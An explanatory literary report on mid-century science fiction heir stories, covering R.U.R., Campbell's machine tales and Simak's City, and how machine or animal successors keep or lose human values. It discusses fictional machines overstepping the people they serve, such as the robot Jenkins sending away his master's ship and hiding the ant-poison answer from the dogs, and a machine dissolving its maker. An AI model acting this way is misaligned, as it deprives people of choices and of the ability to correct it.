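# Benevolent Machine Heirs to Humanity in Mid-Twentieth-Century Science Fiction

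## What an heir story is

Between the 1940s and the 1970s, several American and British science fiction writers imagined humanity losing its place as the leading intelligence without being defeated. In Clifford Simak's *City*, a 1952 book of linked stories, nearly all humans have moved elsewhere, leaving Earth to talking dogs and the robots that look after them.

In this report, an heir is a being or group that replaces humanity as the leading intelligence without conquering it. It can be a machine, an altered animal, a mind with no body or a changed kind of human. In an heir story, such a being inherits the future and the narrative does not treat this as simply a disaster. That last condition is fairly loose. Many heir stories are sad, and a reader may well finish one wishing the humans were still around, but something that seems worth having continues after them.

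### Revolts, invasions and better tools

The best-known way for machines to replace people in fiction is to kill them. The model is Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, which appeared in Czech in 1920 and in English in 1923, and gave English the word "robot". An island factory makes Čapek's robots from an artificial living substance rather than metal, and its engineer has left out every human trait that does not help with work. Customers order them by the thousand. When workers riot against the robots, other people give the robots guns, and governments then use them as soldiers. At the request of Helena, the general manager's wife, the factory's physiologist has secretly made a few hundred robots more like people, and the leaders of the robots' revolt come from this group. The robots kill every human on Earth except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his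 hands as they do.

*R.U.R.* is closer to an heir story than its reputation suggests. Human births have stopped before the revolt gets under way, and the physiologist thinks this is because so many robots have made people superfluous. Even without the massacre, humanity would apparently have died out. In the epilogue Alquist is alone and hopes that robots at least will survive, as "the shadow of man". That looks unlikely, since Helena has burned the only copy of the formula and eight million robots have died within the year. Then two of the newer robots each offer to die in the other's place, and Alquist sends them out into the world as Adam and Eve.

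So the ending is roughly half an inheritance. The killing keeps the play out of the category. The robots' leader, Radius, defends it by telling Alquist to read history and saying that "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings." The robots did keep something human, then, but human violence was about the worst thing they could have kept.

Alien conquest is easier to distinguish from an heir story. The Martians in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) developed independently of humans and want the Earth as territory. An heir has usually received something from humanity, such as its construction, speech, or upbringing, or at least an empty planet.

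In other stories, humans stay in charge and simply have better equipment. In "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray", a comic story from 1942 that Isaac Asimov (1964) reprinted in *The Rest of the Robots*, a robot built to run a machine on the Moon gets lost in the woods on Earth and worries about falling behind its quota. The robot is no threat to human control of the planet.

The line between an heir and a guardian machine is not sharp. A guardian machine directs human life for human benefit while humans still exist. Whether it counts as an heir probably depends on whether the humans could still overrule it.

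### Asimov and the "Frankenstein complex"

Asimov began reading science fiction in the 1930s and grew bored with stories of robot revolt. In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots*, he writes the stock plot, "Robots were created and destroyed their creator", three times in a row to show what reading the magazines was like. He traces it to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and *R.U.R.*, and both of those to Faust, the scholar who suffers for seeking knowledge not meant for man. He says fear of such knowledge faded during the nineteenth century, when people expected science to bring utopia, until poison gas in the First World War revived it.

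Isaac Asimov argued, as an engineer might, that designers would build safeguards into robots just as they do into other manufactured objects. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters, and pressure cookers have safety valves. The safeguards might not be perfect, but designers would make them as good as they could. He based the robot stories he began writing in 1940 on that assumption. Their best-known safeguard is the Three Laws of Robotics: a robot may not harm a human or let one come to harm, must obey humans, and must protect itself, with each law giving way to the ones before it.

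Readers often use "Frankenstein complex" to mean writers' habit of having robots turn on their makers. Asimov used it for something related but slightly different, the fear that people in his stories feel towards robots that cannot hurt them. When AL-76 walks up to strangers, for example, they run, and one of them shoots at him.

Asimov also overstated his case a bit. His summary of *R.U.R.* stops when the robots take over the world and leaves out the epilogue, which does not fit his case. The pulps also had a decent robot before he started. From 1939, Eando Binder published stories about Adam Link, a robot whom people persecute for no good reason. Robohub's *The Original I, Robot Had a Frankenstein Complex* recounts that police kill Adam's dog and put Adam in jail, and that he works out why everyone hates him when he finds a copy of *Frankenstein*. Robohub credits these stories with prompting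 Asimov's phrase.

A robot that does not revolt is not necessarily an heir, and most of Asimov's early robots are servants. But a writer who can assume that the machine will not attack anyone is free to ask what it does when its owners are gone, or when it has become much cleverer than they are.

### Three questions for every story

Heir stories differ a good deal from one another, and three questions bring out most of the differences:

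- What happens to the humans?
- What does the heir keep of them?
- How did the heir come to have it?

The humans may die out, leave, merge with the heir, turn into it, or live on under its care. What happens to them affects how innocent the heir is, because an heir can cause its predecessors' disappearance without conquering them. In *R.U.R.*, the robots had done enough to end humanity before they attacked anyone, just by existing and doing all the work.

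An heir may keep memories, rules, aims, affection or curiosity, and it can easily keep some of these without the others. A machine could hold a complete record of human history and care about none of it, while an animal could have forgotten nearly every fact about humans and still be devoted to them. So when a writer tells us that the heir remembers humanity, we still don't know whether it cares about people or shares their aims.

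Humanity can pass things on in four broad ways. Engineers can build a rule or an aim into a machine. Humans can teach, and the extreme case is uplift, the deliberate raising of an animal species to human-like intelligence or speech. People can merge into a group mind, a single mind formed from many, in which they no longer exist as separate persons. In Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), humanity merges into a computer. Or the heir can grow out of humanity, which is usually called transcendence if humans or their descendants leave behind the human body, or ordinary matter altogether.

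Each route can fail in a different way. A machine with a built-in rule may not understand the rule's purpose. Teaching has to work again in every generation. Merging might save everyone's memories but still end the people who had them. With growth, nobody remains outside the process to compare the result with the original.

### Keeping the rule and losing the reason

Value continuity means that the heir keeps aims, rules of conduct or attachments that humans had and would recognise as theirs. Value loss means that the heir survives, and may flourish, but what humans cared about no longer guides it. Telling the two apart is harder than it sounds, and an invented case may help.

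Suppose the people of a fishing port are dying out, and they leave machines in charge of the harbour with one standing order, to keep the lamp burning every night. The lamp keeps boats off the rocks in the dark, but the people never say so because it seems obvious. After a few centuries, the conscientious machines notice that salt air is corroding the lamp, so they move it to a dry cellar, where it burns well. One night a ship arrives, can't see the lamp, and hits the rocks.

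These machines still follow their orders to the letter, but this is a case of value loss because the safety of sailors guides nothing they do. Suppose that the machines in the next port along the coast let their lamp go out a century ago, since no boats came, but still run down to the shore with ropes when they hear a ship in trouble. They broke the rule but still value the safety of sailors. While both ports were busy, an observer could not have told the two sets of machines apart. The difference shows only once circumstances change, and in an heir story they always have, because the humans have given up their place.

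The case rests on the assumption that an heir should go on wanting what humans wanted, which is open to doubt over a long enough future. Two British writers between the wars provided models for the enormous time scale of many heir stories. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), Bernal, a crystallographer, imagined surgeons moving human brains into cylinders and linking them into compound minds that need never die, until the original human inheritance survives at most as a relic. He estimated that something like this had about an even chance of happening. Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species across two billion years, and his *Star Maker* (1937) covers the history of life in the whole universe.

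Neither Stapledon nor Bernal thought human values should stay fixed. Stapledon warns in his preface that many of our most cherished ideals would look childish to more developed minds, and he hoped that imagining the far future would get readers used to new ones. Bernal thought our values change because we do: "becoming different we desire something new". He doubted that an educated Athenian would have seen modern civilisation as a worthy result of his efforts. *Last and First Men* also contains a small heir story. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, the Sixteenth Men voluntarily create the Seventeenth to replace them, and the Seventeenth do the same with the Eighteenth.

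If Bernal is right about the Athenian, then humans already fail a strict test of continuity with their own ancestors, and a test that everybody fails is not much use. One way to loosen it is to ask how the change came about. An heir that gave up a human aim for reasons it could have explained to the humans differs from the machines with the lamp in the cellar, which never decided anything about sailors. This does not settle every case, because the humans might understand the explanation and still hate it.

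### Magazines, fix-ups and authors

Most of these stories first appeared in pulps, cheap fiction magazines named for the paper they were printed on. *Amazing Stories*, the first magazine to print only science fiction, started in April 1926. *Astounding* followed in January 1930, became *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1938, and became *Analog* in 1960. Rogers (1964), in *A Requiem for Astounding*, estimates that the magazine published about 350 issues in those thirty years and, assuming six stories an issue, about 2,100 stories.

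The business was not a lofty one. Harry Bates, the first editor of *Astounding*, recalls in a foreword to Rogers's book that his publisher printed the covers of thirteen magazines on a sheet with room for sixteen, so that three more covers would have cost very little. The publisher proposed a magazine of historical adventures. Bates did not believe he could find enough good stories for that, and he talked his employer into science fiction instead. (Getting good stories for the new magazine turned out to be harder still, he admits.)

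Writers sold their work to such magazines one story at a time, and an editor's taste had much to do with what was published. John W. Campbell, who edited *Astounding* from 1937, reportedly liked stories in which humans prove better than other intelligences. Later sections call this the human-superiority preference. Writers could submit stories that didn't suit him to other magazines. The eight stories in *The Rest of the Robots* first appeared in six magazines between 1942 and 1958.

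Heir stories have only a few main authors. Asimov trained as a biochemist. Simak worked on a newspaper in Minneapolis. Arthur C. Clarke was English and wrote popular science as well as fiction, and Campbell had been a writer before he became editor of *Astounding*.

Many readers came to the stories later, in books, and often in fix-ups, which join stories first published separately, often with new linking text. The SF Encyclopedia's *Fixup* credits the term to A. E. van Vogt, another *Astounding* regular, and gives as an example his 1951 book *The Weapon Shops of Isher*, built from magazine stories published in 1941, 1942 and 1949. Authors made fix-ups for money. Kirkus Reviews explains that after the Second World War readers were leaving the pulps for paperback novels, and authors who had lived off the magazines needed something to sell. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Fix-up Artist* quotes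 van Vogt's explanation that "a novel would sell whereas the individual stories seldom did".

Some authors rewrote their stories heavily to turn them into one narrative, and others only added links. Either way, a fix-up has at least two dates, and the linking text can be written years after the stories. This matters more than usual with heir stories, because authors often use the links to establish who is looking back at the humans, and how fondly.

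## Machines that carry on after humanity dies out

The simplest way for machines to inherit the world is to still be running when the last humans die. Nobody has to plan it, and the machines need not do anything wrong. John W. Campbell wrote three such stories between 1932 and 1935, before he became an editor who reportedly preferred stories in which humans win. Robert Moore Williams and Lester del Rey, who both wrote for *Astounding*, later took up the idea.

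### Campbell's first heirs

"The Last Evolution" (Campbell, 1932) describes the twenty-sixth century, when the human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to two million for unstated reasons. Machines do all the productive work and live contentedly among themselves, while most people fill their time with athletics and mock battles. A few explore other planets, and fewer still do science.

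Those few scientists work alongside the machines but think differently. A machine reasons step by step from facts until it reaches the correct conclusion, however long that takes. Humans have what the narrator calls "illogical, brilliant imagination", which lets them see roughly what the answer must be without knowing why or how to get there.

Then the Outsiders arrive from another star in a hundred huge ships. The machines struggle to understand what is happening. People built them to cooperate, and they cannot exist without cooperating, so they find it odd that anyone would destroy things to own them when sharing would be easier. Roal, one of the scientists, has to tell them that this is an invasion, and they believe him because "life alone can understand life". Humans therefore contribute an understanding of what an enemy is as well as imagination, though Campbell emphasizes imagination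 much more.

The Outsiders' green rays kill every living thing they touch, down to the microbes, and leave machines unharmed. Earth's machines manage to destroy the first fleet, but nearly ten thousand more ships are a few days away. The machines respond by redesigning themselves:

1. They pool their scientific knowledge in a new brain, F-1, which takes a day to build.
2. F-1 listens in on Roal as he daydreams about hydrogen. Roal wonders why an atom's electron never falls all the way into the proton, and guesses that the two might curve space so far that they end up in a new one. F-1 could not have reasoned its way to this guess, but it can check the guess by working backwards, and finds it perfect.
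3. F-1 builds F-2, a smaller machine that runs on the complete conversion of matter into energy. The effort wrecks F-1. F-2 decides that repairs are not worth the trouble, since its own type is better, and dissolves its maker.
4. F-2 builds a ruler machine, C-R-U-1, to coordinate the others, and within hours they are turning out thousands of tiny warships.

The second fleet sweeps the Earth from pole to pole, and the machines save only Roal and his colleague Trest, because the screen protecting them is too weak to cover anyone else.

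Roal accepts this calmly. He says humans have always been parasites, living first on energy stored by plants and later on food made by machines. They fall ill, die, and need thousands of years to change, whereas machines can improve overnight. He argues that life had to come first because it can start when chemicals mix by accident, whereas a machine that copies itself could not be assembled that way. Roal thinks life has done its duty by producing such machines, and that it is better that man is gone.

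This argument is weak, because it shows at most that the machines needed living makers, not that the makers should disappear once they have finished. Roal also forgets that the machines' best weapon came out of his own daydream a few days earlier. But his approval is important to the story because he is one of the last two humans alive. In return for his blessing, F-2 promises to carry on in humanity's name, "completing the dreams you dreamt".

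F-2 then tries to make a machine that Roal has imagined, one of pure force with no matter in it. His first attempt produces a white globe, which tells him that beings of matter are inefficient and that it can exist alone, then tries to kill him. F-2 destroys it just in time. C-R-U-1 joins him for the second attempt, and they produce a golden sphere that keeps its enormous power in check. The sphere could wipe out the Outsiders, but it decides that this is unnecessary and frightens them into going home.

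Human imagination shaped these last machines, since Campbell credits human intuition with inspiring the power plant that made them, but it is doubtful that they have any imagination of their own. Campbell never shows one of them having a hunch, and F-2, who turns out to be the narrator, calls them "eternal, and omniscient", which would leave them no need to guess.

The machines do seem to have kept the habit of cooperation. Campbell does not explain what F-2 changed between the two attempts, but the white globe fails because of its disposition, and the golden one has the disposition that people gave their earliest machines. Oddly, the people in the story are not very cooperative themselves. They play at war, and Roal advises attacking the Outsiders. Building machines with better characters than their own probably still counts as value continuity, since people can value a trait they lack.

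### A city that nobody switched off

Campbell's next version is much sadder. According to the wiki article *Twilight (Campbell short story)*, publishers kept turning it down until F. Orlin Tremaine asked Campbell for work for *Astounding*. Tremaine liked the story but thought it might confuse readers who knew Campbell for space adventures, so it came out under the name Don A. Stuart.

In "Twilight", Campbell (1934) tells the story through a hitchhiker whom an estate agent picks up in December 1932. He is Ares Sen Kenlin, a scientist from the year 3059. An experiment threw him seven million years into the future, and on the way home he overshot his own time by about a thousand years.

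In that future he found himself near a city in Nevada that people had abandoned at least 150,000 years before. A taxi started at once, and a restaurant served him good food. Machines that nobody had told to stop were still tending the gardens at the top of the city for owners long dead. Kenlin thinks the designers of such perfect machines forgot only "that things shouldn't go on forever."

Some humans survive in a handful of other cities. They are small and gentle, with oversized heads, and some live for three thousand years. A city of 100,000 has about twelve births a year. Even if everyone lived to three thousand, more than thirty would die each year, so they are clearly dying out.

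No animal can take over from them, either. Their ancestors had wiped out diseases, insects and predators, and then had to keep killing, because the species that remained multiplied without anything to hold them back. In the end they had only some plants and a few pets. Dogs grew clever enough to drive simple vehicles in races, and then died out when humans advanced so far that they no longer wanted the company. (The intelligent dogs of Simak's *City* have better luck.)

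The humans are still intelligent. One of them helps Kenlin with his calculations and does extremely difficult integrals in his head, but only when Kenlin asks him to. They wonder about the machines and the stars but do nothing about it. Kenlin concludes that they have lost the curiosity that made man great.

So before leaving he restarts five thinking machines, which somebody turned off ages ago, connects them, and orders them to build "a curious machine", one that has what humans have lost. He allows them a million years if they need it.

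This is a strange bequest, because the dying people have not asked for an heir and Campbell does not show Kenlin consulting them. Kenlin, a visitor from their distant past, decides which human trait deserves to survive, and he is a scientist who regards science as the salvation of mankind. He is touched by the kindness these people have kept through everything, but he does not order a kind machine.

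### Curiosity with nothing left to study

Astounding Stories (1935) billed "Night" as the long-awaited sequel to "Twilight". The machines in "Night" are capable of curiosity. Campbell does not mention Kenlin in the story, but a reader of both will assume that Kenlin's order in "Twilight" to build a curious machine was carried out.

This time the traveller is Bob, a pilot testing what its inventor believes to be an antigravity coil. It distorts time instead and drops him on Earth in the remote future. The Sun is red and gives no heat. Most of the air has frozen and lies on the ground as snow. He walks into a city and finds that even the machines there have stopped working.

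The machines failed because their designers had prepared them for any weather but not for the death of the Sun. Their circuits needed electrical resistances of particular sizes to stay in balance. Extreme cold removes resistance, so the circuits drifted out of balance and the machines stopped for repairs. The repair machines kept fitting new parts, which were just as cold and failed in the same way, until the power ran out. Bob finds them frozen mid-job, with the debris neatly stacked beside them.

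He uses the last of the city's stored energy to call Neptune, reasoning that the machines there must have coped with cold from the start. A ship comes for him, carrying a floating metal globe that speaks into his mind. The globe explains that it belongs to the last generation of man's machines, and that humanity "was allowed to end" long before the Sun cooled.

Campbell's "Night" offers two defences of the machines' failure to save humanity. One is that the machines of the time didn't know how, though they might have managed it with what they have learned since. The other is that it was better for humans to end, because a species without pressure declines without limit. These defences do not fit together very well, since the first assumes that saving humans was worth doing and the second denies it. Dynamic Subspace's *John W. Campbell's "Night"* describes the machines as dropping humanity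 like "so much dead weight", which is fair to the second defence but too harsh on the first.

These machines are also heirs, but they are less innocent than F-2, who fought for the human race and lost, because they watched it decline and, at least in hindsight, approved.

The machines do not enjoy carrying on. Their makers designed them to investigate forever, and they have run out of things to investigate, apart from one problem that they believe they cannot solve and would rather not. Campbell doesn't name the problem, but it is presumably how to find more energy, because the machines are down to the last hydrogen in the solar system and see some hope of rest when it runs out. Bob suspects that they may have been glad to feed him, since making his meals used up an appreciable part of what was left.

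### What makes a task more than a routine

In "Night", Bob thinks the repair machines and the globes on Neptune both have a function but no purpose, although the globes can think and so might be expected to have values. He considers the globes' striving "the more purposeless of the two". The repair machines at least had decay to counter, whereas the globes have no opponent and nothing left to find.

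Comparing the gardening machines in "Twilight" with Kenlin makes it clearer what they lack. Kenlin loved science, but he also valued it as a way of raising mankind. Someone who cares about a task for a reason can notice when the reason no longer applies, or when another task would serve it better. F-2, whose job was to protect the human race, can do this. When protecting them became impossible, he in effect asked himself what else the humans had wanted, and went off to build the thing Roal had imagined. The gardening machines lack this ability, as did the machines that moved the harbour lamp into a cellar.

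Unlike repair machines, the globes on Neptune have a view about what they are doing. They can see that their task has become pointless, and they would apparently like to stop, but they carry on because, as one of them says, "It is automatic with us."

A decent objection to treating this as a failure of inheritance is that human curiosity is fairly automatic too. Nobody chooses to have it, evolution did not supply it for any purpose, and few people could stop being curious if asked. If automatic traits could not count as values, humans would not have many values to pass on.

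The better explanation is probably that Kenlin ordered only one trait. In people, curiosity competes with affection, tiredness, ambition and hunger. They drop a question when somebody needs them, and they often choose their questions because of something else they care about, as a doctor does. The curious machines did receive a human trait, but curiosity without other motives works much like a routine. If Kenlin had also asked for kindness, the globes might have had something to do once the questions ran out, and they might have tried harder to keep humans alive.

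The globes may have a little kindness, since they fetch Bob from Earth, feed him from their dwindling fuel, and arrange his journey home. But Bob had pressed a call button, and they may simply answer calls. Curiosity would explain the rescue equally well, because he was the first new thing to turn up in a very long time. Campbell gives no way of choosing between these explanations, and the globes behave well under any of them.

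### Robots who do not remember humans

Unlike Kenlin's machines, which received a trait but lost the reason for it, the robots imagined by Williams and del Rey may keep the reason even after losing all memory of humanity.

In Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), robots from another world land on a dead Earth, searching for the origin of their kind. They work out from the ruins that creatures of flesh made them, and they find this hard to accept. Del Rey's "Though Dreamers Die" (1944) tells the earlier history. After a plague destroys humanity, the last man reaches a new planet with only robots for company. He entrusts them with the human hope of going on to the stars and orders them to forget that humans ever existed.

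Del Rey's story appeared in the February 1944 *Astounding*. The same issue carried "Catch That Rabbit", one of Asimov's stories about robots as working equipment, according to the contents list in SF Magazines' *Astounding Science-Fiction v32n06, February 1944*. Gnome Press' *The Robot and the Man*, a 1953 anthology, lists del Rey's story before Williams's, which is the order in which the stories take place rather than the order in which they were published.

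The order to forget makes some sense in light of "Twilight", though it looks cruel at first. Without it, the robots might have spent eternity keeping gardens for their makers. Having forgotten them, the robots must treat the journey to the stars as their own idea, and will go only if they want to.

It also raises a difficulty about what it means to inherit a value. A reader who met Williams's robots in 1938 had no reason to think that a human had given them their restlessness, since they might have developed it themselves, as any intelligent species might. After 1944 the same robots, doing the same things, are carrying out a dead man's wish. Whether they inherited the value or only happen to share it therefore depends on their history, which their behavior doesn't reveal. The difference matters to someone who wants to credit humanity with the result, but less to someone who only wants the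 universe to go on containing somebody who cares about reaching the stars.

In a review that Gnome Press quotes, Sam Moskowitz praised science fiction for humanising robots by telling stories from their standpoint. This approach helps with machines like the gardeners in "Twilight", which turn out to have no standpoint, but it may not help with a robot that has many feelings and doesn't know where they came from.

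Del Rey's story "Instinct" deals with that problem. Author Wars' *Instinct* lists it in the January 1952 *Astounding* and in a textbook called *Introductory Psychology Through Science Fiction*. Humans are long extinct, and robots are trying to make a new one. When they succeed and the man wakes, the robots discover that they badly want to serve him, an instinct they had always had but hadn't noticed only because there was no human to serve.

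The robots' time as heirs presumably ends there. They may have stayed devoted with nobody to be devoted to, or they may have carried an old instruction that lay dormant until there was somebody to obey. They could not tell which by introspection, because wanting to serve would feel the same either way.

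## Simak's City: dogs and robots on an Earth that humans left

At the end of del Rey's "Instinct", robots discover a devotion to humans that they cannot explain. Jenkins, the robot at the centre of Clifford Simak's *City*, can explain his, because he is a butler and remembers the family he served. He still remembers them thousands of years later, when hardly anybody else knows that humans existed. He can therefore decide which parts of humanity the next owners of the Earth will hear about, a power that none of Campbell's machines had.

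In Simak's *City*, dogs inherit the Earth after humans leave. Simak told their story in eight magazine pieces published between 1944 and 1951, all but the last in *Astounding*, and Gnome Press published the fix-up in 1952. He wrote new material for the book in the voice of a dog editor, who introduces each tale as a legend of doubtful origin. According to Coats's reference article *City* (2019), a ninth tale, "Epilog", came out in 1973 and joined the book in 1980.

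### How the humans leave

The first tale, also called "City", takes place in 1990. Private planes are cheap, atomic power is plentiful, and food is grown hydroponically. Nobody has to live near anybody else, so families buy country estates and leave their town houses empty. *Post-dog tales about human extinction* (Sýkora, 2021) explains that, in Simak's view, people had never adapted to cities and stayed in them only for economic reasons and for defence. The story was a poor forecast, since the world's urban population grew from 746 million in 1950 to 3.42 billion in 2009, according to Sýkora. But the novelist Robert Silverberg, who knew Simak, doubts in *Introduction to Clifford Simak's City* that he ever meant it as one.

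Spreading out makes people safer because, as Mark Kelly points out in his Black Gate review, *Stories the Dogs Tell*, it leaves no concentrated targets for a nuclear war. It also makes people odd, as "Huddling Place" shows. Jerome Webster lives on the family estate with his robot servants and can hardly bear to leave it. He is the only surgeon who can save Juwain, a great Martian philosopher and an old friend. After a long struggle with his fear of open spaces, Jerome packs for Mars, then learns that the ship has already come and gone. Jenkins sent it away because he was sure his master would not want to travel.

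Juwain's philosophy remains unfinished, and this turns out to matter a great deal.

"Desertion" moves to Jupiter, where explorers use a converter to turn men into Lopers, a native species that can survive the pressure of fifteen thousand pounds per square inch and the poisonous rain. Five men have gone out and none has come back. Kent Fowler, who sent them, goes next and brings Towser, his old dog. As Lopers, they see the deadly storm as drifting purple mist. Towser's fleas stop bothering him, the two of them can talk mind to mind, and both begin to understand things they never could before. The missing men had come to no harm and stayed because they liked it there. Towser refuses to return because the humans "would turn me back into a dog", and Fowler adds, "back into a man".

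### Tyler Webster's choice

Five years later, in "Paradise", Fowler goes back because he thinks everybody ought to know. He finds that he can't describe what he felt in words that people on Earth would understand. Joe, a long-lived human mutant of enormous intelligence, solves this problem by completing Juwain's philosophy, which he has done for his own amusement. The philosophy allows people to sense how somebody else sees and feels things, though Joe explains to Tyler Webster, the chairman of the World Committee, that it does not necessarily make them agree. It could advance humanity by a hundred thousand years in two generations, and it would also make Fowler's news believable.

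Tyler wants the first effect and dreads the second. He expects that people who really understand what Fowler felt will go to Jupiter, and that humanity's ideals and plans will go with them. He can think of no way to prevent this except killing Fowler before he speaks. But no human has killed another for 125 years, and that record is part of what Tyler wants to protect. He lets Fowler live, and most of humanity leaves for Jupiter.

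Sýkora describes this as a victory for deontology, which judges acts by rules, over utilitarianism, which judges them by the total welfare they produce. Tyler certainly sacrifices a great deal to keep a rule. But a utilitarian would have no obvious reason to kill Fowler either, since everyone who goes to Jupiter seems to be far better off there. Tyler considers killing him out of loyalty to humans as humans, with a future of their own, even if that would keep everyone from a happier life. Two human values conflict, and he can't act on either without damaging the other.

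It is not entirely clear that people choose Jupiter freely. Nobody forces them to go, and they are better informed than most people making a big decision, since they can feel beforehand something of what they are choosing. But Joe, out of mischief, spreads the philosophy with a kaleidoscope-like device that alters the mind of anyone who looks into it, so people's minds have already been altered when they agree to leave. If the change only adds understanding, as Joe claims, their consent is probably still valid, though he is not a very reliable source.

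Sýkora compares Fowler's first hours as a Loper with a passage from "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", a 2008 essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom asks readers to imagine health, intelligence and emotions far beyond what any human can now have, and argues that such a life could be extremely worthwhile. The two descriptions are strikingly similar, since in both the mind is sharper, there is beauty that nobody on Earth could have dreamt of, and going back to the old life would be a loss.

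The routes differ, though. Bostrom's imagined person still listens to music and speaks a language that has grown out of English over a century, so at each stage there is something familiar to compare the new life with. Fowler steps into a machine and comes out as another species. But he can step back in, so he can compare the two conditions, which is rare for an heir that has grown out of humanity, and he recommends Jupiter.

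Fowler's evidence may be unreliable, because the change that let him enjoy being a Loper might also have made him overrate it. Sýkora calls the departure a "hedonistic suicide" and links it to the biochemist Ladislav Kováč's prediction that humans will devote more and more of their energy to pleasure until they stop reproducing. Kováč thinks most people would choose a pleasant virtual world over reality, but the philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that we would refuse to plug into a machine that gave us any experience we liked.

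Jupiter is not much like Nozick's machine, because the Lopers are looking at a real planet and seem to learn true things about it. Fowler also behaves like someone who cares about more than pleasure, since he gives up paradise to tell other people about it. Kelly objects to the story's idea that humans have brains they don't fully use, which he calls an attractive notion with nothing behind it. That objection is fair, but it concerns whether such a life is possible, not whether it would be worth having.

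The description fits the people who stay behind much better. In "Hobbies", set centuries later, nearly all the humans left on Earth, about five thousand, live in Geneva. Their needs are met, but they have nothing to do. Some paint or invent elaborate cocktails. Most have gone into tanks to hibernate and dream.

### Speech, hands and a butler

The dogs' rise begins long before this, while the Websters are still at home. In "Census", the census taker Richard Grant visits the family estate and meets Nathaniel, a talking dog. Bruce Webster has operated on dogs so that they can speak and given them contact lenses to improve their sight. A Webster explains that "but for speech and hands, we might be dogs and dogs be men". Robots serve as the dogs' hands, each doing whatever its dog needs fingers for.

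Reactor, an online science fiction magazine, compares this uplift with that of the chimps and dolphins in David Brin's later novels. The biology is shaky, since an operation on a dog's throat would not change its puppies. Silverberg notes that Simak hints at the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which Simak must have known was disreputable science. It is still a useful shortcut, because the dogs are born able to speak and only have to teach their young how to behave.

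Fletcher Vredenburgh, in Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs*, attributes Bruce Webster's work on the dogs to his love of them and his wish for a second race that could develop alongside humanity. Webster does not intend to create a successor, and the dogs inherit the planet because the humans leave.

Grant also meets Joe, who has done something similar for ants but has no affection for them. Wisconsin ants are normally inactive in winter and have to start over every spring. Joe finds a way to keep one colony active all year, and before long it has carts and tiny smoking chimneys. Then he gets tired of the game and kicks the anthill over, and the ants rebuild it.

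In "Hobbies", the dogs have robots and a society of their own. They are trying to bring all animals into a single brotherhood in which no animal eats another, an idea that humans never had. They have only just started, and a hungry wolf who has begun to make friends with them still kills a rabbit. They can also sense "cobblies", creatures from worlds that lie alongside this one. Jon Webster, one of the bored Genevans, sees all this when he visits the old estate, and he decides that the dogs need to be "left unhampered to try for success where the human race had failed", a line that heads the blog post *Dogs take charge* (2018). He goes home and seals Geneva off from the world, with himself and everyone else inside.

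Unlike Tyler, who would not settle humanity's future by force, Jon uses a barrier to settle the future of five thousand people, though they may not notice.

Jenkins stays with the dogs, and over the following millennia he lets them forget about humans. The word "man" drops out of use. The dogs call the few humans still living outside Geneva "websters", with a small letter, as if the family name were the name of an animal.

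Lester del Rey's "The Faithful", published in *Astounding* in 1938, gives some idea of what Jenkins might have been sparing Simak's dogs. Its narrator is also a dog whose ancestors received speech and intelligence from human experimenters. War and plague have destroyed humanity, and the dogs know what they have lost. They find one surviving man, who helps them recruit intelligent apes to serve as their hands, and when he dies they mourn their makers almost as gods. Their lasting attachment to humans counts as value continuity, but they have organised their whole existence around makers who are gone. Simak's dogs have no such grief and are free to take an interest in rabbits and wolves. It is hard to imagine del Rey's dogs starting a brotherhood of animals without asking what Man would have thought of it.

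### The rule against killing

By the time of "Aesop", Jenkins is seven thousand years old and the brotherhood covers the Earth. Dogs have taught many other animals to talk. The carnivores eat at feeding stations, and the dogs' moral code, the Canons, forbids taking any life.

The dogs' ban on killing has not brought complete peace. Ower (1979), in *"Aesop" and the Ambiguity of Clifford Simak's City*, points out that a wolf named Lupus and a bear named Bruin still kill in secret, and that the dogs need wardens and informers to control such animals. In Ower's view, the dogs have taught the other beasts hypocrisy rather than virtue. The ban is also overcrowding the Earth, because animals that neither starve nor eat each other keep multiplying, as the surviving species did in "Twilight". The dogs hope to send the surplus to the cobbly worlds, if they can find out how to get there.

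Then Peter, a young webster, invents the bow and arrow and kills a robin with it, hardly meaning to. Lupus eats the bird to hide the evidence and offers to kill a squirrel who might report it, but Peter decides to confess. Before he can, he meets a cobbly that has been killing animals in the woods, and he bravely stands up to it. Jenkins, whose new body has telepathic powers, reads in the cobbly's mind how to travel between worlds and uses the method to take the websters away for good.

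Jenkins concludes that humans must be killers by nature because Peter made a weapon, though he has lived among peaceful dogs all his life and nobody taught him about weapons. But one boy killing one robin is not much evidence. Jenkins also ignores the 125 years in which no human killed another, a period that ended only because people found somewhere nicer to live. And Peter was ready to own up, as a decent dog would want.

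Ower thinks the cobbly makes it harder to judge whether Jenkins is right to remove Peter. If it is an outside danger, a human who can fight is worth having around, but if it stands for the killer in Peter himself, Jenkins is right. Ower argues that Simak means both. The anger that made Peter dangerous also gave him the courage to face the monster, and the dogs lost both anger and courage when they bred the wolf out of themselves.

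The loss becomes serious in "The Simple Way", which appeared in a lesser magazine in 1951 after Campbell turned it down. Joe's ants are back and have put up a building that never stops growing and will eventually cover the planet. For heavy work, they send tiny robots to burrow into the heads of ordinary robots and take control. Nobody can communicate with the ants. Meanwhile, the dogs now hold a lottery to choose which animals must emigrate to other worlds.

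Jenkins comes home to help a dog named Homer. The websters he took away died out long ago, so he has nobody left to look after, and he can't think of an answer to the ants. He goes to Geneva and wakes Jon Webster, who immediately answers that one poisons ants, using a bait that works slowly enough for them to carry it back to the nest. According to Simak Bibliography's *The Simple Way*, the dogs have no chemistry and have not killed even a flea for five thousand years. Jenkins lets Jon go back to sleep and tells the dogs that the websters had no solution, and the dogs give up the Earth.

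This is the second time someone loses a world by keeping a rule. The humans in "Paradise" had stopped killing one another. The dogs have extended the ban to every living creature, including insects, which is far more than Tyler was asked to respect. A human would recognise the value but might think the dogs had carried it too far. Most people who would refuse to murder Fowler would put down ant poison without hesitation, as Jon does.

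The two cases also differ in who decides. Tyler knew the whole problem, considered killing, and refused. The dogs never make that choice, because nobody tells them that poisoning the ants is possible. They might have been unwilling to do it, and without chemistry they could not have done it soon. Jenkins decides for them, as he did for Jerome when he sent away the ship to Mars because he was sure he knew what was wanted. He may well be right this time, but the dogs have as little chance to correct him as Jerome had.

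### What the dogs remember

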